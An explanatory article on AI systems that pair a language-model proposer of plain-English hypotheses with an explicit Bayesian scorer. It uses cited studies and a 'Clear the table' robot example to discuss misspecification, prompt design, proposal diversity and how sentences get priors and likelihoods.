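# Language models that propose hypotheses for explicit Bayesian scoring

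## What the design is and which problem it answers

Some AI systems combine a language model with an explicit probabilistic model to infer what a person means, or what rule lies behind a few examples. The language model writes candidate explanations in plain English, and the probabilistic model scores each one against the evidence. Much of the work comes from cognitive science, where researchers want to model how people learn so much from so little evidence, but the same method can infer what somebody wants.

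Take the instruction "Clear the table", given to a household robot after dinner. On the table are used dishes, a few other things and a half-finished jigsaw puzzle. The person could mean at least three things:

- A: take the used dishes away.
- B: remove everything.
- C: clear the table, but leave the unfinished puzzle.

Each of these sentences is a *hypothesis*, a candidate explanation of the evidence. The evidence is the instruction and whatever else the robot can observe. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all hypotheses that a system can in principle consider.

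Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines two numbers for each hypothesis. The *prior*, p(h), is the probability of hypothesis h before the evidence counts. The *likelihood*, p(D | h), is the probability of the evidence D if h were true. How probable is it, for instance, that someone who wanted to keep the puzzle would say only "Clear the table"? The product of the two is proportional to the *posterior*, p(h | D), which is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

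p(h | D) ∝ p(h) × p(D | h)

To get probabilities, one divides each product by the sum of the products over every hypothesis in the space. Much of the trouble with Bayesian models comes from this sum.

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, illustrates the arithmetic with two bags of jellybeans. The mixed bag holds one black, one red and two yellow beans, and the yellow bag holds two yellow ones. A friend picks one of the bags with equal probability and draws a yellow bean. The likelihood of that draw is 0.5 for the mixed bag and 1 for the yellow bag, so the posterior for the yellow bag is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 66.7%. After three yellow draws in a row, with the bean returned each time, it is 88.9%. Perfors calls this a "law of conservation of belief", meaning that a learner has a fixed amount of belief and new data only redistribute it among the hypotheses.

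### Why researchers fixed the hypothesis space by hand

In most Bayesian models of this kind, a researcher defines the hypothesis space in advance. The standard method for inferring goals is *inverse planning*. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as a model of how people understand one another's actions. The method infers a goal by calculating how probable the observed actions would be for someone pursuing it. A person who gets up and fills the kettle probably wants a hot drink, since few other goals would make those actions sensible.

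Inverse planning needs a set of possible goals but does not explain where that set comes from. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) object that computational models of goal inference generally assume a small, fixed set of goals and then model how people judge their relative likelihoods. Their test case was Block Words, a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the word. Earlier studies with the game had used a list of 5 to 20 possible words.

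Bayesian program learning has the same feature in a less obvious form. The hypotheses are short programs, and instead of listing them, the researcher supplies a small programming language to write them in. The language allows an enormous number of programs, but the researcher still decides what it can express. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, notes that these models can learn their prior from data while the set of possible concepts stays "hardcoded".

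The sum in Bayes' rule runs over every hypothesis, so someone has to specify the hypotheses, and each one needs a prior and a likelihood that a computer can evaluate. A hand-built space provides all of this, but a small space leaves hypotheses out, and one rich enough to include them is too large to search.

Ellis's experiments show the first half of this problem. In one task, people see batches of coloured shapes and must work out which ones belong to a hidden concept. The comparison system was a strong program learner with 28 building blocks, which the creator of the original dataset had chosen for this kind of problem. Ellis then added two new concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color", and tried them on 16 new participants. People learned them within a few batches. The program learner could not learn either one, however many examples it received,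 because no combination of its building blocks expresses them. Both concepts are easy to put in a sentence, and logic can express them too, given the right building blocks, but the designer had not anticipated them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the short list of possible goals in Block Words with any English word of three to eight letters. With only 9 to 11 blocks, a scenario then had between 145 and 807 possible goals. Exact inference has to simulate a plan for each one, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to their number. That is still manageable, but only because a dictionary lists the possible words, and no such list exists for the things people might want done to a table.

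Program learners need to search much more. The one in Ellis's comparison made about a billion search moves to find roughly 45,000 distinct concepts. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, describe an earlier system for learning list-processing algorithms from examples, which searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example. They say the older models either restrict in advance what anyone could learn or require an excessive amount of sampling.

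Language models greatly reduce these numbers. Ellis's system needed 100 proposals per batch of shapes and matched human answers somewhat better than the billion-move search did. With a budget of 5 proposals, Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system predicted human accuracy on the list algorithms far better than the 500,000-program search. Comparing the number of guesses slightly favors the newer systems, because one proposal from a large language model takes far more computation than one search move, even before counting training. Still, the gap is wide enough that a proposer that uses the evidence probably does waste far fewer guesses.

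### When the truth is missing

*Misspecification* means that no hypothesis the system considers is true or close enough to the truth. Bayesian updating has no built-in response to this. It divides all the probability among the hypotheses it is given, even if none of them is close enough to the truth.

Suppose we add a third bag to Perfors's jellybean example. The learner doesn't know this bag exists, but the friend has been drawing from it all along. If the next bean is black, the yellow bag has a likelihood of zero because it cannot produce a black bean, so the mixed bag gets the whole posterior. The learner is now 100% certain that the beans come from the mixed bag, which is false, even though the calculation contains no errors.

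If the bean had been green, both likelihoods would have been zero and the posterior would have been undefined, which would at least have warned us that neither hypothesis fit. But modellers usually allow for a small chance of error, as Ellis does, so that one odd observation does not eliminate a good hypothesis. This also makes it harder to notice when no hypothesis fits, because the posterior then favours whichever one is least bad.

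Robots that learn from people run into the problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm to bring the cup closer to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses about what people care about includes distance from the table. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't help because, according to Bobu and colleagues, such methods reason about which hypothesis is correct but not whether any of them is. Their earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), gives a similar case in which a person pushes the robot because she wants it to stay farther away from her. If none of the robot's hypotheses covers that wish, the robot treats the push as evidence about something else and changes its objective in a way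 she never intended.

Bobu and colleagues doubted that enlarging the hypothesis space would fix this, because even a complex model is not guaranteed to cover everything, and repeatedly enlarging the space to fit the latest data risks overfitting.

How much misspecification matters depends on what the system does with its answer. In the table example, suppose the robot's list contains only A and B, but the person wants C. The posteriors of A and B will add up to one whatever the evidence. If B has the higher posterior, the robot breaks up the puzzle. If A does, the robot removes the dishes and leaves the other clutter, which is a much smaller mistake. If the table held only dishes and the puzzle, A and C would call for the same actions, so having A on the list would be enough.

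### Proposer and scorer

The hybrid design keeps Bayes' rule but drops the hand-written hypothesis space. Its *proposer* is a language model that reads the evidence and writes candidate hypotheses, often between a handful and a hundred. Its *scorer* is an explicit model that weighs each candidate by prior and likelihood. For example, given the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, the proposer might write "powers of two", "even numbers" and some worse hypotheses. The scorer then checks every candidate against every number, so the proposer can be unreliable as long as it is occasionally right, which is all Ellis requires of it.

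The scorer can also use a language model. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses one both to generate the hypotheses and to estimate the likelihoods, so in the main version of its system only the final calculation, Bayes' rule, happens outside the language model. In all these systems, a person can read and object to the hypotheses, their weights and the rule for combining them.

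Weighting hypotheses by how well they fit the data can improve accuracy, as one task in *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) illustrates. The task was to discover from labelled examples that the label is 1 exactly when a number's digits add up to an even number. Zhang, Lian and Li ran an existing method, which settles on a single plain-language hypothesis, five times and combined the results by equal vote. Accuracy averaged 67.2%, because the runs that had found a wrong rule outvoted those that had found the right one. Their own system, which weights its hypotheses by fit, reached 100% every time. Picking the best of the five runs with hindsight also gave 100%, so the five already included a good hypothesis.

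The obvious alternative is to ask a language model directly what the person wants. The model returns an answer, perhaps with a probability, but nobody can tell how much of it came from prior assumptions and how much from the evidence. In one experiment by Gelpí and colleagues, the task was to infer somebody's restaurant preferences from their movements. GPT-4o assigned the best-supported hypothesis a probability of 1.2% when asked directly, while the hybrid built on the same model assigned it 48.4%.

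That comparison dates from early 2025 and used a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the size of the gap doesn't indicate how a current system would perform. Piriyakulkij and colleagues, who also relied mainly on an older model, GPT-4, leave open whether future language models could learn to imitate sound probabilistic inference without outside help. If they could, the case for an explicit scorer would rest more on being able to inspect the weights it assigns to hypotheses than on accuracy.

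The right hypothesis may not be among the candidates. The scorer computes a posterior over only the hypotheses the proposer wrote, so the sum in Bayes' rule leaves out all others. According to Ellis, the approximation is good provided the proposals account for much of the posterior probability over the full, unsearchable space.

Long before these systems existed, Perfors distinguished a learner's *latent* hypothesis space, which is everything it could represent, from its *explicit* space, which is what it is actually considering. Perfors compares the latent space to all the documents an English typewriter could produce, which include *The Tempest* but no poem in Russian, and the explicit space to the pages typed so far. On this view, every learner has a latent space and cannot get outside it. If some process could add hypotheses to that space, the rules of that process would define a larger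 space that is just as fixed.

The latent space of a language model that writes English sentences is vast, and it certainly contains intent C, which takes one line to write down. But the explicit space is only the few dozen sentences that the model happened to produce this time. If those are A, B and several rewordings of A, the robot is no better off than it was with the two-item list. Researchers who build these systems acknowledge this risk. Piriyakulkij and colleagues concede that their approach cannot learn what the pretrained model does not already understand, and Gelpí and colleagues warn of biased or stereotyped proposals. Replacing the fixed list with a language model may only relocate misspecification, from what a researcher failed to anticipate to what the proposer fails to write.

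## How the language model proposes hypotheses

In the simplest case, the language model proposes a hypothesis by finishing a sentence. To get hypotheses about a set of numbers, Ellis gave a language model four sample concepts, including "The number is even" and "The number is a power of 3". The prompt then listed the numbers the learner had seen and ended with "The number is". The model's completion was the hypothesis. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so running the same prompt again can produce a different hypothesis.

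The *proposal distribution*, q(h | D), gives the probability that the proposer writes hypothesis h when shown evidence D. It determines only which hypotheses reach the scorer. If a proposer writes "powers of two" in 40 of 100 samples, that doesn't make the rule 40% likely to be true. We need q to have high *coverage*, the chance that the proposed candidates include an adequate hypothesis.

Suppose a robot asks a language model what "Clear the table" could mean, and each answer has a 5% chance of being intent C, which leaves the puzzle where it is. Five independent answers will include C 23% of the time, twenty answers 64% and a hundred over 99%. But if the chance is only 0.1% per answer, even a hundred answers will include C less than 10% of the time. Drawing more candidates therefore works well only if the model proposes the right hypothesis at least occasionally.

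### Searching for one best description

Researchers were searching through sentences for hypotheses before they could prompt a large language model to write them. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) trained two small neural networks. The first applied a description to examples, for instance by judging whether an image matched a caption. The second took examples and wrote descriptions that might fit them. On a new task, the second network proposed a fixed number of descriptions, the first scored each one against the examples, and the system kept the best-scoring one.

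In one task, the system saw four images that shared a property, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to decide whether a fifth image also had it. With 10 proposals per task, it was right 70% of the time. The best comparison systems reached 64%, and guessing would give 50%. Its chosen descriptions rarely matched the true ones, but getting part of a description right, such as that the concept involved a circle, was often enough.

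In another task, the system had to work out how a hidden rule had changed five words and apply the same change to a sixth. It got 66% right with a single proposal and 80% with the best of 100 proposals. Only the number of proposals changed, so the 14-point gain came from the extra proposals.

This system kept one description and discarded the others, so its answer would not show whether another description fitted the examples almost equally well. Its proposer also had a very small range, because the image captions it learned from contained only 30 different words. It needed 9,000 training tasks to learn to write these captions.

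By 2023, researchers could replace that network with a general-purpose language model and a prompt. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, September 2023) and *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2023) both did so with GPT-4, which wrote candidate rules that ordinary software tested against the examples. Neither system used a prior or computed a posterior, and both still returned a single best answer, but the papers measured the proposing step in much more detail.

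### What the prompt contains

A proposer's prompt usually describes the task, gives a few solved examples from other tasks and presents the evidence. Wang and colleagues worked on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Their prompt explained the setup, gave each grid as rows of numbers with a key to the colours, and included two other puzzles with human-written explanations. For concepts about shapes, Ellis showed the model three worked examples and asked for ten different rules, as simple and general as possible.

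Instructions like these steer the proposals, sometimes strongly. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that plays a version of Zendo. In this game, players build arrangements of coloured blocks and learn whether each one obeys a hidden rule. In the first round, the system prompted the model for simple rules only, excluding counts, such as "there are two blue blocks", and negative rules, such as "there is no green block". Starting simple made sense because the prior favours short rules and later revisions can add detail. According to the paper, banning negative rules also made the system more accurate and more humanlike.

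Yet one of the game's ten hidden rules, "nothing is upright", is negative. The revision prompt doesn't repeat the ban, so the system could still reach this rule later. Even so, the prompt had reintroduced the designers' view of which hypotheses were worth considering. Similarly, telling the robot's proposer to list only things the person wants done would make intent C harder to reach, because half of C is about something to leave alone.

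The hypotheses a model proposes also depend on how the prompt describes the evidence. The Zendo researchers turned each scene into text by listing five attributes of every block, including its colour, its size and which other blocks it touched, but not its exact position. The five attributes were enough for all ten rules, but they gave the proposer no basis for a rule about the precise distance between two blocks. Likewise, the robot's proposer is unlikely to write intent C if the text description of the camera image mentions "various objects" instead of a half-finished puzzle.

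Sometimes a system has to propose hypotheses without any evidence. In Ellis's shape task, learners make their first guess before seeing an example, so the first prompt contained only a list of the possible shapes, colours and sizes and a request for 100 rules. Andreas and colleagues' agent, which searched for buried treasure on a series of maps, also started with no observations. Its proposer wrote 100 descriptions of where the treasure might be, and the agent made about ten attempts with each and kept the most successful description.

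Proposing hypotheses without seeing the data can work when there are few sensible descriptions. The hints people had written for the treasure game used 74 different words, and only 446 of the hints were distinct. But when Ellis removed the observed numbers from the prompt in the number task, the system's predictions fitted human judgments poorly, because there are too many possible number concepts to guess the right one blindly.

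### Drawing candidates and merging duplicates

The number of candidates varies widely between systems. Qiu and colleagues drew one or five at a time, the 2024 Zendo system asked for 15 in each of five calls, and Wang and colleagues drew 64 for each ARC puzzle. Ellis got 100 by requesting a list of ten rules ten times. Asking for lists gave more variety than repeatedly asking for a single rule, with no loss of quality, probably because the model can avoid repeating earlier items in the same list but has no access to the output of separate runs.

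The model still proposes some rules more than once, and Ellis removes the duplicates before scoring. Otherwise a rule would gain weight just because the model writes it often. A standard statistical correction for this exists, but it requires the value of q, which GPT-4 does not provide.

Removing identical sentences still leaves paraphrases. Suppose intents A and C have the same prior and the same likelihood, and the proposer writes A in three different wordings and C in one. A scorer that treats these as four separate hypotheses will give A 75% of the posterior instead of the correct 50%, only because A was worded in more ways.

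When the hypotheses are turned into programs, one can merge paraphrases by comparing what the programs do. Two number rules that accept the same numbers between 1 and 100 can count as one rule. For the robot, one can compare actions instead, since "take the used dishes away" and "clear the dirty plates" call for the same movements. But this kind of merging is only safe for the current scene, because two intents that call for the same movements there may call for different ones in another scene.

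Wang and colleagues merged hypotheses by having GPT-4 itself summarise the 64 for each puzzle into eight. They did this to save money, because each remaining hypothesis then needed eight programs. The system solved 30 of 100 puzzles with the summaries, and 33 when a person instead picked a correct hypothesis from the original 64, wherever there was one. Summarising therefore lost little accuracy on this test, but the summaries were often vaguer than the originals and sometimes omitted the correct hypothesis. One summary described duplicating shapes "according to the specified pattern" without specifying the pattern. GPT-4 still wrote a working program from it, presumably because the prompt for writing programs also included the example grids.

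Vagueness could do more damage with intents. A summary that merged A, B and C into "tidy the table in a sensible way" would be true of all three but give the robot no information about the puzzle.

### Sending a failed candidate back

A rule that fails on some of the evidence may be nearly right, so most systems ask the model to fix it. In Qiu and colleagues' system, software runs every candidate rule on the examples and selects the one that gets the most right. GPT-4 then receives the examples that this rule got wrong, with both the correct output and the rule's output, and writes new candidates. The loop stops when a rule fits every example or after a maximum number of rounds. For instance, "select the smallest item" might fit the first two lists in a task but fail on the third, and GPT-4 would then revise it to "select the first item".

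The method was tested on four kinds of task: finding out which objects set off a machine, translating invented commands into sequences of symbols, working out how a rule changes lists of numbers, and solving ARC-style puzzles on small grids. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the system got every new example right.

| Method | Machine | Commands | Lists | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
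| GPT-4 answers directly, with no rule | 28.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 1 candidate, 1 round | 45.0 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 candidates, 1 round | 48.0 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 candidate, up to 3 rounds | 47.0 | 95.0 | 52.8 | 6.9 |
| 5 candidates, up to 3 rounds | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |

On the lists, drawing more candidates added about ten points, as did revising a single candidate, and doing both added nearly twenty. On the invented commands, revision helped much more than extra candidates did, and combining them worked less well than revision alone. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the system was overfitting, which a prior is meant to prevent, because it chose rules only by how well they fitted the examples it had seen.

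Extra samples helped only when something checked them. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the list tasks directly five times and took a majority vote, which solved 38.0% of the tasks, slightly fewer than a single answer did.

Wang and colleagues revised the program but not the English hypothesis. If a program crashed or gave a wrong grid, GPT-4 was given the error and tried again, up to three times. This raised the score with summarised hypotheses from 24% to 30%, with most of the gain in the first round. Some programs failed even though the hypothesis was correct. GPT-4 wrote a correct hypothesis for 49 of the 100 puzzles but a working program for only 33 of those 49, so a system that dropped every hypothesis whose program failed would have discarded 16 correct ones.

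The Qiu loop revises the best candidate, while the 2024 Zendo system leaves the rules that fit well unchanged and asks GPT-4 to rewrite the ones that fit worst. The prompt asks only for small edits, such as adding an attribute or changing a colour. In one run, the system kept the rule "There must be a blue block" for several rounds, until an arrangement with a blue block touching a green one broke the hidden rule. The system then changed its rule to "there must be a blue block touching a red block". Small edits are easy to check, but they keep the search near its first guesses. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* compares the process to what philosophers call normal science, which makes piecemeal changes within an existing framework and doesn't produce a new one.

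In their 2026 system, Piriyakulkij and colleagues include all of the current hypotheses in the prompt when asking for new ones. This makes the results depend on the order of the evidence, as people's conclusions do. Someone who sees 30, 31 and 33 tends to settle on "numbers around 30" and to keep that hypothesis even when the next numbers, 24, 21, 36 and 39, suggest multiples of three. If the 31 comes late in the sequence, people settle on multiples of three and ignore it. The system made the same mistakes, which counts in its favour as a model of human learning. In a household robot, this would be a defect, because an early wrong guess about what someone wants could persist despite later evidence against it. Occasionally proposing hypotheses from scratch, using all the evidence, would be a simple precaution.

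### Writing a rule and applying it

Qiu and colleagues called language models "phenomenal hypothesis proposers" but found them bad at applying their own hypotheses. When GPT-4, instead of the software, applied the rules it had written to new examples, accuracy fell on every kind of task. On the invented commands, it fell from more than 80% to almost zero.

Wang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 made better use of a correct rule in plain English when a computer carried it out. Given explanations written by people, GPT-4 solved 45% of the ARC puzzles when it turned each explanation into a program for the computer to run, and 19% when it drew the output grid itself.

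This is a practical reason to separate the proposer from the scorer, at least where software can do the checking. That reason is weak for "Clear the table", where no program can calculate the likelihoods and the scorer often has to rely on a language model too.

The praise for language models' ability to propose hypotheses is based mainly on GPT-4, so it may not apply to other models. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) compared several models and found that the accuracy of their hypotheses varied widely with the model and the subject. In a test with colour words, most models other than GPT-4-turbo tended to write inaccurate hypotheses. When inferring vocabulary, most models were right only 10–20% of the time. Many of the hypotheses from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, were incoherent.

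A weak proposer can still be useful on an easy problem. On the number concepts, Ellis replaced the original proposer, Codex, with the largest version of Llama 2. With few samples, Llama 2 fit human judgments worse than Codex did, but with enough samples it nearly caught up. This is expected if Llama 2 proposes the right hypothesis only occasionally, because drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is right.

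All of these measurements come from models of 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4's ARC scores in particular are long out of date. Models that work through a problem step by step before answering should be much better at applying a rule they have just written. The gap Qiu and colleagues found may therefore be smaller now, and on simple rules it may have disappeared. But running a program takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so there is still little reason to have the language model apply the rule itself.

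### How varied the proposals are

A large set of candidate hypotheses is much less useful if most of them express the same few ideas. The Zendo experiments give some indication of how quickly the benefit of adding candidates falls. In one version of the system, GPT-4 proposed rules from all the evidence at once and never revised them. It scored an average of 6.16 out of 8 on the test scenes with one call, which gave 15 hypotheses, and 6.18 with ten calls, which gave 150.

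The later calls may have mostly repeated the rules from the first, or they may have added new rules that were no better. The score was well short of 8, so there was room to improve, but 135 more hypotheses did not help. The version that revised its rules after each experiment rose from 6.15 with one call to 6.55 with five, then fell to 6.38 with ten. These are averages over five runs and the differences are small, but they suggest that giving the model new evidence and asking it to change a specific rule produces more useful variety than repeating the same question.

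The ARC results suggest the same. Wang and colleagues sampled 64 hypotheses per puzzle, using a fairly random setting, and found no correct hypothesis for 51 of the 100 puzzles. If each sample had a 5% chance of being correct, all 64 would be wrong less than 4% of the time, so the chance was probably well below 5% for most of those 51 puzzles. GPT-4 seems to have been able to describe some puzzles within a few dozen attempts and hardly able to describe the others at all.

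When people supplied the descriptions, the score rose only from 33% to 45%, because GPT-4 often failed to turn even a good description into code. On this test, writing the program was at least as big an obstacle as finding the hypothesis.

One way to get more varied hypotheses is to make the sampling more random. This usually produces more wrong answers too, which Qiu and colleagues think is why majority voting did not help in their tests. A hybrid system can tolerate more wrong answers than a chatbot can, because the scorer filters them out. Asking the model for a list of different hypotheses, as Ellis did, is a gentler way to get similar variety.

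How the language model was trained may also matter. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. They think ordinary pretraining on text is closer to the way people learn associations. They also argue that probabilistic reasoning needs many plausible hypotheses, while the training of reasoning models rewards a single best answer, a concern that applies to any hybrid system.

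The concern is reasonable because reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more probable at the expense of the rest, so a hypothesis that seldom earned a reward could become too rare to sample. But Piriyakulkij and colleagues only argue this and do not test it by using a reasoning model as the proposer. Their choice of GPT-4 also doesn't fully avoid the concern, because OpenAI trained that model with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

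A narrower proposal distribution can improve coverage. If training raised the chance of the right hypothesis from 5% to 30% per sample, five samples would include it 83% of the time instead of 23%, even if the other samples were all alike. This seems plausible for number rules and grid puzzles, where one answer is correct and training can reward it. But the right reading of "Clear the table" depends on who is speaking and what they care about. If most people who say it mean A, a model trained to give the single best reading will learn to answer A, and its chance of proposing C could fall so low that a hundred samples would not include it.

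## How a sentence gets a prior and a likelihood

Once the proposer has written the right hypothesis, the scorer still has to rank it above the others, which requires a prior and a likelihood for each sentence. In the jellybean example, both came from counting bags and beans. Counting can't provide a prior for "clear the table, but leave the unfinished puzzle", so designers have to choose another method, and their choice can decide which hypothesis ranks first.

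### Scoring rules about numbers

Likelihoods are simplest in the number game, a classic experiment in cognitive science. A participant sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 that belong to a hidden concept and judges how likely other numbers are to belong to it too. Ellis gave each candidate rule h this likelihood:

p(x | h) = (1 − e) · 1[x in h] / |h| + e / 100

Here x is one observed number, and |h| is how many of the numbers from 1 to 100 fit the rule. The term 1[x in h] equals 1 if x fits the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The formula describes someone who usually picks a random number that fits the rule but, with a small probability e, picks any number from 1 to 100. The likelihood of several observed numbers is the product of their individual likelihoods.

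The rule "even numbers" has 50 members, while "powers of two" has seven (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). If we ignore noise, a single example of 16 favors powers of two by a factor of 50/7, or about 7. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 together favor it by (50/7)^4, or about 2,600. Both rules fit all four numbers, but someone choosing even numbers at random would be very unlikely to pick only powers of two. People's judgments follow the same pattern. After seeing only 16, they think 64 is about 50% likely to belong. After seeing all four numbers, they are almost certain that the other powers of two belong, while they consider 24 possible and 23 very unlikely.

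The noise term is the small allowance for error mentioned earlier. If e is 0.1, a number that isn't a power of two has a likelihood of 0.001 under "powers of two", compared with about 0.13 for a number that is. One exception therefore lowers the rule's likelihood by a factor of about 130, which several examples that fit the rule can offset.

Dividing by |h| only makes sense if the examples are random members of the concept. If the learner picks a number and somebody answers yes or no, a "yes" to 16 is just as likely under the broad rule as under the narrow one.

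### A hypothesis that repeats the data

The preference for small sets can favor a hypothesis that merely lists the examples. When the examples were 98, 81, 86 and 93, Ellis's proposer generated both "between 80 and 100" and "either 98, 81, 86, or 93". The range has 21 members and the list has four, so without noise the list's likelihood is higher by a factor of (21/4)^4, or about 760. With e at 0.1, the factor is still about 700.

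No rule can have a higher likelihood than the list, because any rule that fits all four numbers has at least four members. Yet the list is useless for prediction, since it implies that 90 doesn't belong. Only a low prior can rule it out, and that prior has to be more than 760 times lower than the range's.

The supplement to Ellis's paper prints five hypotheses for each set of examples, and two of the five for these numbers just list the numbers. If the five are samples from the posterior, like those in the paper's main figure, the list kept substantial probability even though the prior counted against it.

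The same thing can happen with intents. Suppose a person carries two plates, a glass and a fork to the kitchen and then asks the robot to carry on. The hypothesis "She wants those two plates, that glass and that fork in the kitchen" fits her actions perfectly, but a robot acting on it would treat the job as finished. A system that picks the best-fitting hypothesis can make this mistake whenever the proposer restates the evidence.

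### Four ways to set the prior

One option for the prior is the probability that a language model gives the sentence. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the words in the sentence gives the probability of the whole. Ellis used CodeGen, a small open model trained on source code, hoping that such a model would be better at judging precise rules. The prompt introduced an example of a number concept and started it with "The number is", and the prior was the probability that CodeGen would continue with the hypothesis.

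That prompt had to leave out the observed numbers. A language model that has just read 98, 81, 86 and 93 is likely to repeat them, so the list would get a high probability even if the hypothesis fit it poorly.

When computed without the evidence, this prior can be strong enough to reject the list. Suppose the model gives each number from 1 to 100 the same probability, 1/100. The list contains four numbers and the range contains two, so if we ignore the other words, the range has a prior 100^2, or 10,000, times higher. This outweighs the factor of 760, and the range ends up about 13 times as probable as the list. A real model's probabilities would differ, partly because round numbers such as 80 and 100 are common in text. But the calculation shows why the method is attractive. A hypothesis that copies out the data has to include many surprising details, and each one lowers its prior.

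A cruder option is to count words and give shorter hypotheses a higher prior. The preference for shorter explanations is old. *Solomonoff induction*, which *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) summarises, treats explanations as computer programs and gives more prior weight to those with shorter descriptions. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* made the prior for a Zendo rule inversely proportional to its number of words. In its other task, finding out what sets off a machine, it gave every hypothesis the same prior.

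The researchers also considered steeper penalties. Dividing by the square of the word count already left the system with mostly short rules. They thought an exponential penalty, which shrinks the prior by a constant factor for every extra word, would be too harsh. The table shows how each penalty would affect the priors of the three readings of "Clear the table" if they were the only candidates. For the exponential penalty, I halved the prior for each word.

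| Intent | Words | Divide by words | Divide by words squared | Halve for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the used dishes away | 5 | 24% | 13% | 11% |
| B: remove everything | 2 | 61% | 82% | 88% |
| C: clear the table, but leave the unfinished puzzle | 8 | 15% | 5% | 1% |

B has the highest prior in every column just because it is short, and it is the reading that breaks up the puzzle. Length penalties on intents generally favour sweeping intents over careful ones, because stating an exception takes extra words.

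A prior based on word count also does little to penalize hypotheses that only restate the data. "Either 98, 81, 86, or 93" has six words and "between 80 and 100" has four, so the prior favors the range by a factor of 1.5, or 2.25 with the squared penalty. Both are far too small to offset the factor of 760 by which the likelihood favors the list. A word count treats "86" and "or" the same, although "86" is much harder to guess.

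A prior can also come from data about people. Ellis's fitted prior has this form:

p(h) ∝ exp(θ · φ(h))

The function φ is a *sentence embedding*, which turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers such that sentences with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The vector θ contains one weight for each number, and the prior is the exponential of the weighted sum. This value isn't yet a probability, but it doesn't need to be, because Bayes' rule divides by the total over the candidates.

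The fitting step chooses θ so that the system's predictions match people's answers. Suppose 90% of the people who see 98, 81, 86 and 93 think that 90 belongs to the concept. A sentence that just lists the four numbers implies that it doesn't, so fitting changes θ to lower the prior of sentences like that. Participants only have to give yes-or-no answers, without stating the rule they had in mind. Fitting θ and the model's other adjustable parts, about 400 parameters in total, took an hour or less on a laptop.

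A prior fitted to human judgments also reproduces human mistakes. When Ellis fitted the system to the correct answers instead, it became slightly more accurate than people but matched their answers less well. Matching people's answers is the goal when modeling human learning. Human judgments are also a sensible starting point for a robot that has to guess what people want, but it matters whose judgments they are. If few of those people ever leave a puzzle on the dinner table, the fitted prior for C will be too low for a household where somebody does it every week.

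A system can also use a prior without calculating it. Zhang and colleagues used as their prior the distribution of hypotheses that a language model generates from a general prompt. They could not calculate the probability of a complete hypothesis under that distribution, so they drew ten samples from it per run and then used only the likelihood. The prior's only effect is that a hypothesis the model rarely writes will rarely be among the ten.

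Ten samples can't represent odds of 760 to 1, because a hypothesis is either among them or not. If one of them only restates the data as a list, nothing but its fit limits its weight. The model had also already seen a first batch of data when it wrote the ten hypotheses, so they come from something closer to a proposal distribution than a prior. In practice, the system may be protected by repeatedly testing hypotheses on new batches, since a list of the first ten examples doesn't predict the next ten.

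### Why rewording an idea changes its prior

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, but a prior should belong to the idea they express. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" can mean the same thing in context but have to share the available probability. If an idea has many natural wordings, each gets only a small part of the idea's probability.

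Comparing single sentences can reverse the order of two hypotheses. Suppose a language model gives the wordings of intent A a total probability of 6%, spread evenly over ten sentences such as "take the used dishes away" and "clear the dirty plates". It gives the wordings of intent B a total of only 2%, nearly all of it on "remove everything". A is three times as probable as B, but each sentence for A has a probability of 0.6%, so the comparison will put B ahead by more than three to one.

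A better language model wouldn't necessarily fix this. According to *Apples to Apples?* (2026), the assumption that paraphrases should get similar probabilities is common but has no theoretical basis, since two paraphrases seldom carry exactly the same information. Even if they did, one might be the more common way to say it.

In principle, the solution is to add up the probabilities of all the sentences that express the same idea:

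p(idea) = sum of p(sentence) over every wording of the idea

*Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) takes this view. Because nobody can list every wording, the paper groups the outputs a model generates by meaning and counts how many fall into each group. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also groups wordings by meaning, and it tracks the probability that falls outside all the groups, which at least shows how much is missing.

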